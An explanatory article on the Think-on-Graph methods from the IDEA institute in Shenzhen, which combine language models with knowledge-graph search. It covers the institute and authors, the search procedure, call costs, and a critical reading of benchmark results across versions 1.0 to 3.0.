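# Think-on-Graph: IDEA's research on language models that reason over knowledge graphs

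## Who built Think-on-Graph and what problem it addresses

Think-on-Graph (ToG) is a method for answering factual questions. It combines a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as things connected by named links. The model starts from something the question mentions, follows the links that seem useful, and repeats this until it has enough facts to answer. The answer should then rest on stored facts that a person can inspect, rather than come straight from the model's memory. Researchers at the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA), a research institute in Shenzhen, released the first version in July 2023 and have since published two successors.

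### The institute and the authors

Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, founded IDEA in 2020. He publishes as Heung-Yeung Shum and appears in Chinese sources as Shen Xiangyang. HTCZ (2023), a Shenzhen government site, describes the institute as specialising in AI, the digital economy and advanced technologies, with Shum as head of its council. The Futian district government and the district's science and technology bureau co-organised the institute's first annual conference, where five research centres showed their work (IDEA, 2021). IDEA's stated aims include the "industrial implementation" of its research and the incubation of businesses.

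Jian Guo is the senior figure behind Think-on-Graph and a corresponding author on all three papers. SAIF, a finance school in Shanghai where Guo is an affiliate professor, describes him as a founding member who helped Shum set up IDEA. In *Knowledge-driven AI and Think-on-Graph*, his slides for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Guo gives his titles as Executive President of IDEA and Chief Scientist of AI Finance and Deep Learning. By November 2025, IDEA's conference handbook, *会议手册* (2025), listed him as acting president and still head of the finance and deep learning centre.

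The finance connection helps explain the choice of topic. Guo trained as a statistician, started a tenure-track post at Harvard and later worked in quantitative investment. According to his HKUST(GZ) biography, *GUO Jian 郭健*, his centre's projects include a knowledge graph of financial behaviour and techniques for reasoning over it. In one of his ICLR slides, he compares ChatGPT with IDEA's own finance model on whether Huaxi, a listed Chinese company, is a major shareholder in the optical-components firm Source Photonics. Facts about ownership fit well in a graph, and an analyst would want to see where the answer came from.

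Interns did much of the work on *Think-on-Graph*. The first author, Jiashuo Sun of Xiamen University, was an intern at IDEA (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Sun shares equal credit with Chengjin Xu of IDEA and two other interns, Lumingyuan Tang of the University of Southern California and Saizhuo Wang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Shum, Chen Lin of Xiamen and Yeyun Gong of Microsoft Research Asia are also co-authors. The conference version adds a ninth author, Lionel Ni, the president of HKUST's Guangzhou campus. HKUST reported that Ni signed a research partnership between the campus and IDEA. Only Xu and Guo co-wrote all three papers, so the series is better seen as the work of Guo's group than of one fixed team.

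### Facts as a graph

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple: an entity, a relation and another entity. Two triples that Sun and colleagues use as illustrations are:

- (Canberra, capital of, Australia)
- (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese)

Australia appears in both triples, which connects the two facts. A hop is a step from one entity to another along a relation. Canberra to Australia is one hop, and Australia to Albanese is a second. The whole chain is called a reasoning path. "Who is the prime minister of the country whose capital is Canberra?" is therefore a two-hop question, and no single triple is enough to answer it.

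The order of the terms in a triple affects its meaning. Sun and colleagues reverse the order at one point, when they write the first triple as the English sentence "The capital of Canberra is Australia."

The main graphs here are Freebase and Wikidata, two large public collections that volunteers helped build. Software normally reads them through SPARQL, a query language in which the user specifies which relations to follow from which entity. A well-formed query returns exactly what the graph holds, but it returns nothing if the graph lacks the relation or stores it under a different name, and such gaps are common. Some Freebase entities have no name and appear in Sun and colleagues' reasoning paths as "UnName_Entity".

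### Why language models get such questions wrong

Sun and colleagues mainly criticise language models for hallucinating (presenting false statements as fact), struggling with complex reasoning and doing badly where knowledge has to be current, accurate and traceable. Without outside help, a model can draw only on its internal knowledge, which is stored during training in its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output). Sun and colleagues add that these parameters are difficult to change afterwards, so a model cannot easily take in specialised facts that its training left out.

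Recent facts are an obvious weakness of language models. In an early draft, Sun and colleagues ask which party holds the majority in the country where Seoul is located. They point out that a model can reason correctly at every step and still give the wrong answer, because the party it learned about in training has since lost power.

Language models struggle with specialised facts for a different reason, which is that their training text may have contained few or none of them. Guo's slides give an example from Jin Yong's martial-arts novels, asking whether Duan Yu or Hong Qigong is the better fighter. He labels two parts of GPT-4's reply as hallucinations, then presents a knowledge graph of Jin Yong's characters as the remedy. The test is slightly odd, since the two men belong to different novels and a keen reader could argue for either. The shareholder question better illustrates what the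 centre wants to use the method for.

Multi-hop questions add another problem, because an error at one step carries into the steps after it. If a model gets each hop right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a three-hop question right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For example, Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT which state is home to the team whose fight song is "Renegade". It answered Florida, naming the Florida State Seminoles, whose mascot is Renegade. The graph links the song to the Pittsburgh Steelers, so the answer is Pennsylvania. ChatGPT's second hop, from team to state, was correct, but it had started from the wrong team.

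ChatGPT gave that answer under chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps before it answers. The technique often helps with reasoning, but it supplies no new facts, so a factual error just appears earlier, in the intermediate steps. On two sets of test questions, Sun and colleagues found that its accuracy tended to fall as the questions required more relations.

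The usual remedy for missing facts is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant material and gives it to the model along with the question. The material is usually text, and the program ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Think-on-Graph 2.0* that this ranking can miss that "Global Financial Crisis" and "The 2008 Recession" are the same event, or that *Harry Potter* and *Fantastic Beasts* have the same author. Multi-hop questions depend on such links. The passage that answers the second hop may share little wording with the question, because the question never mentions the entity that connects the two hops.

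Microsoft's New Bing, a chatbot backed by a search engine, gave the same wrong answer to the "Renegade" question as ChatGPT in July 2023. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the method, and doesn't show how often search fails. Sun and colleagues also objected that models could accept only short inputs, which left little room for retrieved facts, but that limit has loosened a great deal since 2023.

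### Loose and tight combinations

If text retrieval struggles with links, a database made of links is a natural thing to try, and several groups had connected language models to knowledge graphs before IDEA did. Sun and colleagues' main conceptual point is about how to connect them. They distinguish a loose combination, written LLM ⊕ KG, from a tight one, written LLM ⊗ KG. (The symbols are only labels. There is no arithmetic behind them.)

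In a loose combination, the model does not take part in the search. Typically, it translates the question into a database query, the database runs the query, and the model phrases the result. Guo's slides describe two systems that show the range of this approach. KB-BINDER has the model draft a SPARQL query, replaces the draft's entities and relations with the most similar ones in the graph, and runs the query. Instead of running a query, KAPING finds the entities in the question, collects the triples around them, and adds to the prompt those most similar to the question. In both systems, a fixed procedure selects the facts given to the model.

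In a tight combination, the model chooses each step of the search. The program shows it the relations that lead out of the current entity, and the model picks the promising ones. The program then fetches the entities at the other end, and the model judges whether it has enough information to answer. If it does not, the search moves one hop further out.

The main example is the question "What is the majority party now in the country where Canberra is located?" A loosely coupled system would translate this into a query that finds Canberra's country and then follows a relation such as "majority party". The graph has no such relation, so the query returns nothing, even though the graph holds facts relevant to the question.

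A tight system can choose each step as it searches. *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a survey, describes the first steps of one such search. The model starts at Canberra and looks at its neighbours, among which Australia scores highest. That is not enough for an answer, so the model looks at Australia's neighbours next. It finds no "majority party" there, but "prime minister" leads to Anthony Albanese. The model learned in training that Albanese leads the Labor Party, so it answers Labor.

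The example does show that a loose system is brittle. It must name a relation before it has seen the graph, so it fails whenever its guess doesn't match what is stored, while a tight system reads the available relations first and can use a related one. But the example presents this contrast in its most extreme form. KB-BINDER already repairs relation names that the graph lacks, and a loose system could also try another query when a result is empty. With enough retries, it would start to resemble a tight one. It is less clear that matching by similarity would ever get from "majority party" to "prime minister", where the model's general knowledge seems to contribute something that string-matching cannot.

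Relying on that general knowledge also means the answer does not rest entirely on stored facts. The path has no triple giving Albanese's party or showing that the prime minister's party holds the majority. The second assumption is usually safe in a parliamentary system, but it would have been wrong in Australia from 2010 to 2013, when the country had a minority government. Someone checking the path could trace the links between Canberra, Australia and Albanese, but not the rest of the reasoning.

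The idea of letting the model direct the search was not entirely new either. Two months earlier, *StructGPT* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had presented a system in which a model alternates between reading from a structured source, through purpose-built interfaces, and reasoning about what it has read. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and describe StructGPT as "a special case of ToG", which is true only for knowledge graphs, since StructGPT also handles tables and databases. On graphs, ToG mainly adds a wider search that keeps several candidate paths open at once.

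Other researchers have adopted these terms with somewhat different meanings. *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge* (2025), another survey, also sorts methods into loose and tight coupling, but according to whether the model refines what it retrieves from the graph or uses it unchanged. It describes loose methods as simple and modular, which helps anyone who has to maintain one.

### The papers and the claims

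The series so far consists of three papers:

- July 2023: *Think-on-Graph*, the original method, which searches an existing knowledge graph. Sun, Xu and colleagues presented it at ICLR on 9 May 2024.
- July 2024: *Think-on-Graph 2.0*, which searches documents alongside the graph. It appeared at ICLR 2025.
- September 2025: *Think-on-Graph 3.0*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), which builds its own graph from documents. Several of its authors also list a company, DataArc Tech, as an affiliation.

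For the first version, Sun and colleagues claim four advantages:

- It reasons more deeply than a language model alone, which in practice means that it does better on questions with several hops.
- Users can trace an answer back to the triples behind it, and correct a triple that turns out to be wrong.
- It works with different language models, graphs and prompts, without any further training.
- It lowers costs, because a small model using ToG can beat a much larger one, GPT-4 included, "in certain scenarios".

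ToG can save money by skipping training and running a cheaper model, but each question takes many more calls to that model than an ordinary prompt would. Whether ToG is cheaper overall depends on which model it replaces and how many questions there are to answer.

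## How the original method searches a graph, and how accurate it was

ToG makes so many calls because it uses the language model in nearly every step of the search. The method uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best partial paths at each step. The width, N, is the number of paths it keeps, and the depth limit, D, is the maximum number of hops. Sun and colleagues set both to 3.

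### The search, step by step

The model starts by picking out the topic entities, which are the things in the question from which a search can begin. There can be up to N of them. Each round then has five steps:

1. The program lists every relation attached to the current entities. It uses two fixed queries, one for links leading out of an entity and one for links leading in.
2. The model picks the relations most likely to help and divides a total score of 1 among them. The program keeps the best N and discards the others, which is called pruning.
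3. The program fetches the entities at the other end of those relations.
4. The model scores these entities in the same way, and the program again keeps the best N paths.
5. The model replies yes or no to whether it can now answer. After a yes, it answers using the paths. After a no, a new round starts from the entities just kept.

In the last step, the model is prompted to judge whether the triples "and your knowledge" are sufficient to answer the question, so it can stop at a path that doesn't contain the answer. If it hasn't judged them sufficient after D rounds, it answers from its internal knowledge alone. Correct answers produced this way still count towards ToG's score.

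In the question about the majority party in Canberra's country, Canberra is the only topic entity. The model keeps three relations: "capital of", "country" and "territory". Each leads to a single entity, so there is nothing to choose between in step 4, and the round ends with three paths:

- (Canberra, capital of, Australia)
- (Canberra, country, Australia)
- (Canberra, territory, Australian Capital Territory)

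The model outputs "no", so the next round starts from Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. Two of the three paths lead to the same place, so the search continues from two places instead of three.

A question with two topic entities gives the search two starting points. For "Who influenced Arthur Miller that was influenced by Lucian?", the best path runs from Miller to William Shakespeare to Lucian, with a score of 0.75. Another runs from Lucian to Socrates to Parmenides, and the third runs from Miller to an unnamed education record and back to Miller. The last two are useless, but they did no harm here because the model had all three paths when it answered.

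Xiang and Wu (2026), in *Tournament on Path*, a master's thesis from Gothenburg, criticise the pruning steps because the model scores relations and entities without seeing the path that led to them. They also find that models are bad at giving absolute scores, which tend towards 0 or 1 or are the same for many candidates. ToG only has to pick the best candidates, so a ranking would be enough. When Xiang and Wu replaced ranking with scoring in one test of their own system, accuracy on a set of multi-hop questions fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. The drop is large, although the test used a small model and 200 questions.

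### ToG-R, the cheaper variant

In ToG-R, the model still prunes relations but no longer prunes entities. The program fetches the entities that the remaining relations lead to. The model then receives the chains of relations and all the entities at their ends, and judges whether it can answer. If it can't, the program picks N of those entities at random and continues the search from them.

A random draw can work because entities at the end of the same relation are usually the same kind of thing, so they tend to have similar relations of their own. Suppose a relation leads from a novelist to twelve books. From any of the books, the next hop could go to a publisher or a publication date. But if the question is about one particular book, a random draw of three will miss it three times out of four.

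ToG-R ignores the entities along a path, which also helps when those entities have no names. Freebase often links a person to a college through an unnamed education record, which gives a model nothing to score. In an example from Sun and colleagues, ToG-R avoids this problem by following two relations from Sampson Salter Blowers, an eighteenth-century graduate, to Harvard College.

ToG, like ToG-R, may use random sampling. According to Xiang and Wu, it does so when an entity has too many neighbours to show the model, and so can discard useful ones before any are scored.

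### What a question costs

Each round of ToG takes up to N calls to prune relations, N calls to prune entities and one call to judge whether the paths are enough. That makes 2N + 1 calls a round, or 2ND + D over D rounds, and the final answer takes one more. ToG-R saves the N calls for entities:

- ToG: 2ND + D + 1 = (2 × 3 × 3) + 3 + 1 = 22 calls at most
- ToG-R: ND + D + 1 = (3 × 3) + 3 + 1 = 13 calls at most

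These formulas leave out the call that extracts the topic entities, so the true maximum is one call higher when the model has to extract them.

Sun and colleagues found that ToG averaged between 7.6 and 14.3 calls to the language model per question, depending on the dataset, with the highest average on the most complex questions. One round of searching and an answer take at most eight calls, so the lowest averages suggest that many searches ended after a round or two. Even so, ToG takes roughly eight to fourteen times as many calls as asking the model directly.

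Sun and colleagues suggested scoring all the candidates for a pruning step in one prompt, which would reduce the maximum number of calls to ten for ToG and seven for ToG-R. According to the instructions for the official code, IDEA-FinAI's *ToG*, users need to install Freebase or Wikidata on their own machine first.

### The 2023 results

Sun and colleagues tested ToG on nine datasets with three models that are now several generations old: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), WebQSP, GrailQA and QALD10-en mostly contain questions that require combining several facts, while those in Simple Questions require only one. WebQuestions is a general question set. T-REx and Zero-Shot RE ask for the missing entity in a triple, and Creak asks whether a statement is true. ToG searched Wikidata for QALD10-en, T-REx, Zero-Shot RE and Creak, and Freebase for the others.

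The scores below are exact match, the percentage of questions where the answer matched the reference answer. The ToG columns give the better of ToG and ToG-R. The last column gives the best earlier result from a system fine-tuned (trained further) for the task.

| Dataset | ChatGPT, chain-of-thought | ChatGPT with ToG | GPT-4 with ToG | Earlier fine-tuned best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 38.8 | 58.9 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
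| WebQSP | 62.2 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| GrailQA | 28.1 | 68.7 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| QALD10-en | 42.9 | 50.2 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
| Simple Questions | 20.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 85.8 |
| WebQuestions | 48.5 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 56.3 |
| T-REx | 32.0 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
| Zero-Shot RE | 28.8 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 74.6 |
| Creak | 90.1 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 88.2 |

ToG improved on chain-of-thought prompting in every comparison, often by a lot, but chain-of-thought was not always the strongest baseline. On CWQ, ChatGPT scored 45.4% with self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. ToG led chain-of-thought by 20.1 points there and self-consistency by 13.5, which is still a substantial lead for a method that needs no training.

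The reported figures support the claim of best results on six of the nine datasets, but that count depends on GPT-4. With ChatGPT, ToG beat the earlier best on three: QALD10-en, Zero-Shot RE and Creak. (Sun and colleagues add WebQuestions in their appendix, but their own figures are 54.5 for ToG and 56.3 for the earlier system.) Even with GPT-4, ToG lost narrowly on CWQ and badly on T-REx and Simple Questions. The Simple Questions result is odd, since one-hop questions should need the easiest searches. Perhaps fine-tuned systems learn from thousands of training examples which relation a given wording refers to, while ToG has to choose the relation without that training.

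Some of the six wins are also weaker than they look. On Creak, ChatGPT with self-consistency scored 90.8% without any graph, already above the earlier best of 88.2%. Full ToG with ChatGPT raised that to 91.2%, or about five more questions out of 1,371, although ToG-R did better. On WebQSP, ToG won by half a point, or about eight questions out of 1,639.

To save money, Sun and colleagues tested ToG on only 1,000 randomly chosen GrailQA questions. Chance could move a score on that many questions by two or three points either way, which is not enough to explain ToG's six-point lead over the earlier record. The choice of measure matters more than the sample size. The earlier record, 75.4, is the exact-match score of Pangu, the system in *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (2022). Pangu answers by building a database query, and exact match on GrailQA conventionally checks the query rather than the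 answer. On F1, which compares the answers a system returns with the full reference list, Pangu scored 81.7, so ToG's 81.4 on its own measure looks more like a tie than a new record.

Pangu also had a version that learned only from examples in the prompt. Drawing on a pool of 1,000 training examples, it reached 56.4% exact match on GrailQA, above the 53.2% that Sun and colleagues list as the best earlier result from prompting. ToG with ChatGPT scored higher than both.

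The reference answers are not fully reliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, who built a newer question set called KGQAGen-10k, found wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions in existing knowledge-graph datasets. A half-point difference in scores therefore means little, though these flaws are less likely to explain a 20-point difference.

### Which parts do the work

To find out which parts of ToG mattered, Sun and colleagues changed them one at a time and retested on 1,000 questions each from CWQ and WebQSP. These are the main results for ToG with ChatGPT:

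| Setup | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no graph | 37.6 | 62.0 |
| Standard ToG, on Freebase | 58.8 | 76.2 |
| Pruning by Sentence-BERT | 51.7 | 66.3 |
| Pruning by BM25 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
| Best single path only | 30.1 | 46.1 |
| Wikidata instead of Freebase | 54.9 | 68.6 |

BM25 and Sentence-BERT measure how similar two pieces of text are, and both take little compute. BM25 compares words, and Sentence-BERT compares meanings. If either one does the pruning, a question needs only D + 1 calls to the language model, or four at the standard depth. On CWQ, both kept about two thirds of ToG's gain over chain-of-thought, so a good part of the benefit there comes from simply having the graph. On WebQSP, Sentence-BERT kept less than a third of the gain, and BM25 did worse than using no graph. Keeping five paths instead of three raised the Sentence-BERT score on WebQSP from 66.3%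 to 68.5% without adding model calls. That is still far below the 76.2% ToG scored with the language model doing the pruning, so using the model to choose links does seem to matter.

On both datasets, following a single path was less accurate than using no graph. Sun and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up along the path. The result also suggests that a wrong path can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly from memory. Accuracy rose with both width and depth up to 4, the largest value tested for each, but the gains shrank beyond a depth of 3 because few questions need more than three relations.

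The Wikidata results are probably the better guide to how ToG would do elsewhere. CWQ and WebQSP were made from Freebase, so Freebase is unusually likely to hold the facts needed to answer their questions. On Wikidata, ToG's lead over chain-of-thought fell from 21.2 points to 17.3 on CWQ, and from 14.2 to 6.6 on WebQSP. Wikidata's size may partly explain the drop, since a larger graph gives the model more candidates to sort through.

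The format of the paths made less difference to ToG. Writing them as sentences instead of triples lowered its score by 0.2 points on CWQ and about three on WebQSP. ToG-R's score fell by around eight or nine points when its chains were written as sentences, because the prompts grew too long.

### Tables that disagree

Sun and colleagues' tables conflict on whether ToG-R's lower cost comes with lower accuracy. For CWQ, the main results give ToG-R 58.9% and ToG 57.1% with ChatGPT, and 69.5% and 67.6% with GPT-4. A table comparing the language models has the same four numbers with the two variants swapped. The main results are more likely to be right, because an appendix repeats them and ToG-R is also slightly ahead in the 1,000-question test, at 59.2% to 58.8%.

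On GrailQA, ToG-R with ChatGPT scores 56.4% in one table and 66.4% in another. Using the model to prune entities, as ToG does, would add 12 points by the first figure and about two by the second. With GPT-4 it adds only 1.1 points, so 56.4% looks like a typo. If so, ToG-R scores close to ToG on most of the datasets. The clear exception is Simple Questions, where ToG-R trails by about eight points with either model.

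### Whether a small model with a graph can replace a large one

Sun and colleagues base their claim about small models on a comparison of Llama-2-70B with GPT-4 using chain-of-thought prompting. The claim holds comfortably on CWQ, where GPT-4 scored 46.0% and Llama-2 scored 53.6% with ToG and 57.6% with ToG-R.

On WebQSP, Llama-2 beat GPT-4 only with ToG-R, scoring 68.9% against GPT-4's 67.3%. That lead is about 26 questions out of 1,639, small enough to be luck. With full ToG, Llama-2 scored 63.7%. Another table gives the two Llama-2 scores as 69.4% and 64.1%, which still puts only ToG-R ahead of GPT-4.

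The comparison is also uneven because Llama-2-70B had a graph and GPT-4 did not. When both had one, GPT-4 was well ahead, and the graph raised its score on CWQ by 23.5 points, compared with 18.5 for Llama-2. Llama-2-70B was not a small model either, and Sun and colleagues ran it on eight A100 data-centre graphics processors.

Results from newer models have not strengthened the claim. Xiang and Wu reran ToG on open models, with 200 questions per dataset. Llama 3.3 70B scored 34.5% on CWQ and 43.0% on WebQSP, both far below what Sun and colleagues reported for Llama-2, an older model of the same size. The smallest model they tried, from Google's Gemma 4 family, scored 12.0% and 22.0%. DeepSeek R1, which is far larger, scored 46.0% and 72.0%.

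Xiang and Wu blame much of Llama 3.3's poor results on formatting. ToG's program requires replies in a strict layout, and wordier models break it. They were also testing ToG as the baseline for a rival system and had less reason to tune its prompts, so ToG may be able to do better than it did in their rerun. But if formatting is the cause, switching models takes more work than Sun and colleagues suggest by calling the method "plug-and-play".

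## How versions 2.0 and 3.0 added documents and built their own graphs

ToG can find only what its graph stores, and a graph mostly stores links. Ma and colleagues illustrate this limit with two athletes, the runner Craig Virgin and Lukas Verzbicas. A graph can connect the two men, but it lacks the details of Verzbicas's competition record. An article about Verzbicas could supply them, but a text search that starts from Virgin is unlikely to find it. ToG-2 therefore follows links in Wikidata to select which documents to read, and uses those documents to select which links to follow next.

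Ma and colleagues also call this tight coupling. The first paper used the term for a model guiding a graph search, but here it means that results from the graph guide the search of the documents, and vice versa.

### The ToG-2 search

The program first matches names in the question to entities in Wikidata, and the model drops any that are too general to start from. If the question is which island Indonesia's capital is on, the model keeps "Indonesia" and drops "island". The program then fetches passages from the Wikipedia pages of the remaining entities, and the model judges whether they are enough. An easy question can end there. Otherwise, each round has five steps:

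1. The program lists the relations of the current entities, and the model scores all of them in one prompt. For Craig Virgin it discards "place of birth", because a town is unlikely to reveal much about a runner's performance.
2. The program follows the remaining relations to a set of candidate entities and collects the documents about each one.
3. A retrieval model, which is much smaller than a language model, scores every passage against the question. Each passage carries a short sentence stating the link that led to it, so the score takes the link into account.
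4. The program keeps the ten best passages, uses them to rank the candidate entities, and retains the top three.
5. The model reads the triples, the passages and its notes from earlier rounds. It either answers or writes down useful clues and a new search query.

The ranking in step 4 uses this formula for a candidate entity c:

score(c) = Σ sₖ · exp(−αk)

Here k is a passage's rank, sₖ is its relevance score, and the sum covers only the top-ten passages that belong to c. The factor exp(−αk) gives lower-ranked passages less weight, and α sets how fast the weight falls.

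Suppose a school has the top passage, scored 0.9, and an Olympic Games has the next two, scored 0.8 and 0.7. With α = 0.5:

- School: 0.9 × 0.607 = 0.55
- Olympics: (0.8 × 0.368) + (0.7 × 0.223) = 0.45

With α = 0.1, the school scores 0.81 and the Olympics 1.17, so the order reverses. A large α favours the entity with the single best passage, while a small α favours an entity with several good passages. Ma and colleagues give no value for α, so it is unclear which kind of entity ToG-2 favours.

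The original ToG lost a lot of accuracy on WebQSP when a text-matching program did the pruning. ToG-2 seems to lose little or none. Ma and colleagues compared several tools for choosing entities on a sample of AdvHotpotQA, a difficult subset of HotpotQA, whose questions each require two Wikipedia articles. The best retrieval model slightly outscored a language model, and even BM25 came close. This is probably because a passage gives such tools much more to compare with the question than an entity name alone does. The language model still chose the relations, though, so this was an easier test than the one in the first paper.

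### Calls and time

Over D rounds, ToG-2 makes 2D calls to prune relations and judge the evidence, D − 1 calls to rewrite the query between rounds, and one to choose the starting entities. At a depth of 3, that gives:

2D + (D − 1) + 1 = 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 calls at most

The formula omits the check before the first round, so the true maximum is at least ten. That is still less than half of ToG's 22.

On HotpotQA, ToG-2 averaged 5.4 calls and 27.3 seconds per question, compared with 16.3 calls and 69.3 seconds for ToG. Plain retrieval, which fetches passages once and then answers, took 10.2 seconds.

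A breakdown by stage suggests a smaller time saving. On AdvHotpotQA, ToG-2 took about 16 seconds a round and averaged 2.17 rounds, which comes to 35 seconds. ToG took about 25 seconds a round and averaged 1.71 rounds, or 44 seconds. Ma and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of timings. ToG-2 is faster in both, but the saving could be from a fifth to three fifths.

### Results with GPT-3.5

The scores below are all percentages from tests with GPT-3.5. FEVER and Creak consist of statements to verify, so their scores measure accuracy, while the others measure exact match. Chain-of-Knowledge, a rival method, draws on both text and Wikidata but doesn't use one to guide the search in the other. ToG-FinQA is IDEA's own set of financial questions.

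| Dataset | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | ToG | Chain-of-Knowledge | ToG-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 65.9 | 67.9 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| AdvHotpotQA | 23.1 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| QALD10-en | 42.0 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 47.1 | 54.1 |
| FEVER | 51.8 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Creak | 89.7 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| Zero-Shot RE | 27.7 | 29.5 | 88.0 | 75.5 | 91.0 |
| ToG-FinQA | 0 | 0 | 14.0 | – | 34.0 |

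Ma and colleagues claim that ToG-2 has the best result on six of the seven datasets among methods that use GPT-3.5 without further training. The six include FEVER, but that was a draw, because Chain-of-Knowledge led by 0.4 points when the prompt contained three worked examples and ToG-2 led by 1.2 when it contained six.

The AdvHotpotQA results are the best evidence for the design. Plain retrieval added almost nothing and the graph alone added three points, but the two together added almost 20. Self-consistency, which needs no retrieval, reached 34.4% on the same questions, so the combination's advantage over the best simple alternative is closer to nine points.

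The table may understate ToG-2's improvement over ToG on WebQSP. ToG's 76.2% matches its earlier score on Freebase, but ToG-2 searched Wikidata, where ToG had scored much lower.

Ma and colleagues read a random sample of 50 AdvHotpotQA results to see where the answers came from. The useful clues came from passages alone for 42% of the answers they classified, from triples alone for 10%, and from both for 32%. The model needed neither for the remaining 16%. On AdvHotpotQA, then, the graph mostly served to find the right document. On Creak, which has simpler statements, triples alone were enough for 42% of the sample.

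Some smaller features matter less. Removing the filter on starting entities lowered the WebQSP score from 81.1% to 77.6%. Also removing the model's notes between rounds raised it to 78.0%, although the notes improved scores by 1.7 points on AdvHotpotQA and 3.0 on QALD10-en.

### Stronger models gain less

Ma and colleagues also ran AdvHotpotQA with other models:

| Model | Alone | With ToG-2 | Gain in points |
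|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 17.9 | 30.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8 | 34.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.1 | 42.9 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.7 | 53.3 | 5.6 |

The two small models did better with ToG-2 than GPT-3.5 did alone, which supports the claim that retrieval can make up for a model's smaller size. The abstract makes this claim for Llama-2-13B, a model that doesn't appear in the results. But GPT-4o without retrieval beat GPT-3.5 with ToG-2, and it gained less than a third as much from ToG-2 as GPT-3.5 did. FEVER shows the same pattern, where GPT-3.5 gained 11.3 points and GPT-4o gained 3.9.

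Ma and colleagues attribute this to memorization. Most language models are trained on Wikipedia, and GPT-4o has memorized more of it. Newer models have presumably memorized even more, so ToG-2 probably helps even less on questions about Wikipedia. If ToG-2 remains useful, it is more likely to be for documents that no model was trained on.

### The financial questions

ToG-FinQA tests that case. IDEA collected 17,013 Chinese financial statements from 2023 and used them to build a graph of companies and other organisations, with relations such as supplier, customer and subsidiary. The graph is very sparse, with about 672,000 entities but only 566,000 links. One of ToG-FinQA's 97 questions concerns the suppliers of the company ZEC. The graph lists two of these suppliers, whose documents contain the relevant information about recycling.

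GPT-3.5 answered 34.0% of the questions correctly with ToG-2, 14.0% with ToG, and none with plain retrieval or chain-of-thought prompting. GraphRAG, a Microsoft method that builds a graph from documents and summarises it, scored 6.2%. With GPT-4o, ToG-2 scored 36.1%, which amounts to two more correct answers than with GPT-3.5. That difference is too small to support Ma and colleagues' view that stronger models benefit more.

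IDEA wrote the questions in a way that favours its own method. A program sampled paths from the graph using set patterns, such as supplier–customer–supplier, and people then turned suitable paths into questions. Every question therefore had a path to its answer in the graph that ToG-2 searched, whereas a real analyst's questions might not. The test shows that ToG-2 can use a path when one exists, although it still fails about two times in three.

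### What happens when the graph has gaps

Ma and colleagues tested the dependence on the graph more directly by deleting parts of it at random, using 100 HotpotQA questions:

| Share of relations and entities kept | Exact match |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 30%, with a wider and shallower search | 29% |

The drop at 80% could be chance with so few questions, but the drop at 30% could not. At 30%, ToG-2 did no better than GPT-3.5 did on AdvHotpotQA without retrieval. Keeping eight entities per round instead of three, and stopping after two rounds, recovered six points.

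The thinning removed more of the graph than the percentages suggest, because the program dropped items both when it listed relations and when it fetched entities. If it did so independently, a neighbour with a single link had a 9% chance of being kept at the 30% level (0.3 × 0.3) and a 25% chance at the 50% level. That makes 35% at the middle level quite a good result. However, the program dropped items at random, whereas gaps in real graphs tend to involve obscure entities, where the model's memory is also weakest.

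### ToG-3 builds its own graph

ToG-2 needs a graph whose entities already have documents attached, but most organisations have only the documents. GraphRAG and a similar system, LightRAG, avoid this requirement by having a language model extract a graph from the documents before anyone asks a question. Wu and colleagues argue that this works badly with the smaller models that companies run on their own machines, because these models miss facts, leave out detail, or return triples in a format the program can't read. ToG-3 instead starts with a thin graph and improves the part each question needs.

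The graph has three kinds of node:

- Passages of up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) from the documents.
- Triples that the model extracts from the passages, each linked to its source.
- Community summaries, which are short descriptions of small clusters of entities that tend to occur together.

A single embedding model represents the meaning of every node as a list of 1,024 numbers, so one search can return a specific fact, the passage it came from or a broad summary.

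Wu and colleagues divide the work among four "agents", which are roles rather than separately trained systems:

- The Constructor builds the graph and later revises parts of it.
- The Retriever fetches the five nodes closest to the question.
- The Responser drafts an answer.
- The Reflector judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

If the Reflector accepts the evidence, the search stops. Otherwise, the Reflector writes a simpler sub-question, the Constructor revises the subgraph (the part of the graph retrieved so far) to suit it, and the Responser tries again. After a set number of rounds, the Responser has to answer from whatever the search has gathered.

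In one example, the system must find the nationality of the performer of "When The Stars Go Blue". The first subgraph links the song to Ryan Adams but doesn't include his nationality. The Reflector asks who performed the song, and the Constructor adds the triple (Ryan Adams, nationality, American). The second sub-question, about what else Adams is known for, doesn't help. The Reflector then asks for his nationality directly, and the system answers that he is American.

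The added triple does not have to come from the documents. The Constructor's prompt allows it to fill in missing facts that are "strongly supported", and the example in the prompt adds Marie Curie's chemistry Nobel from the model's prior knowledge. The Responser's prompt forbids prior knowledge, but the Responser cannot distinguish triples added this way from those extracted from the documents.

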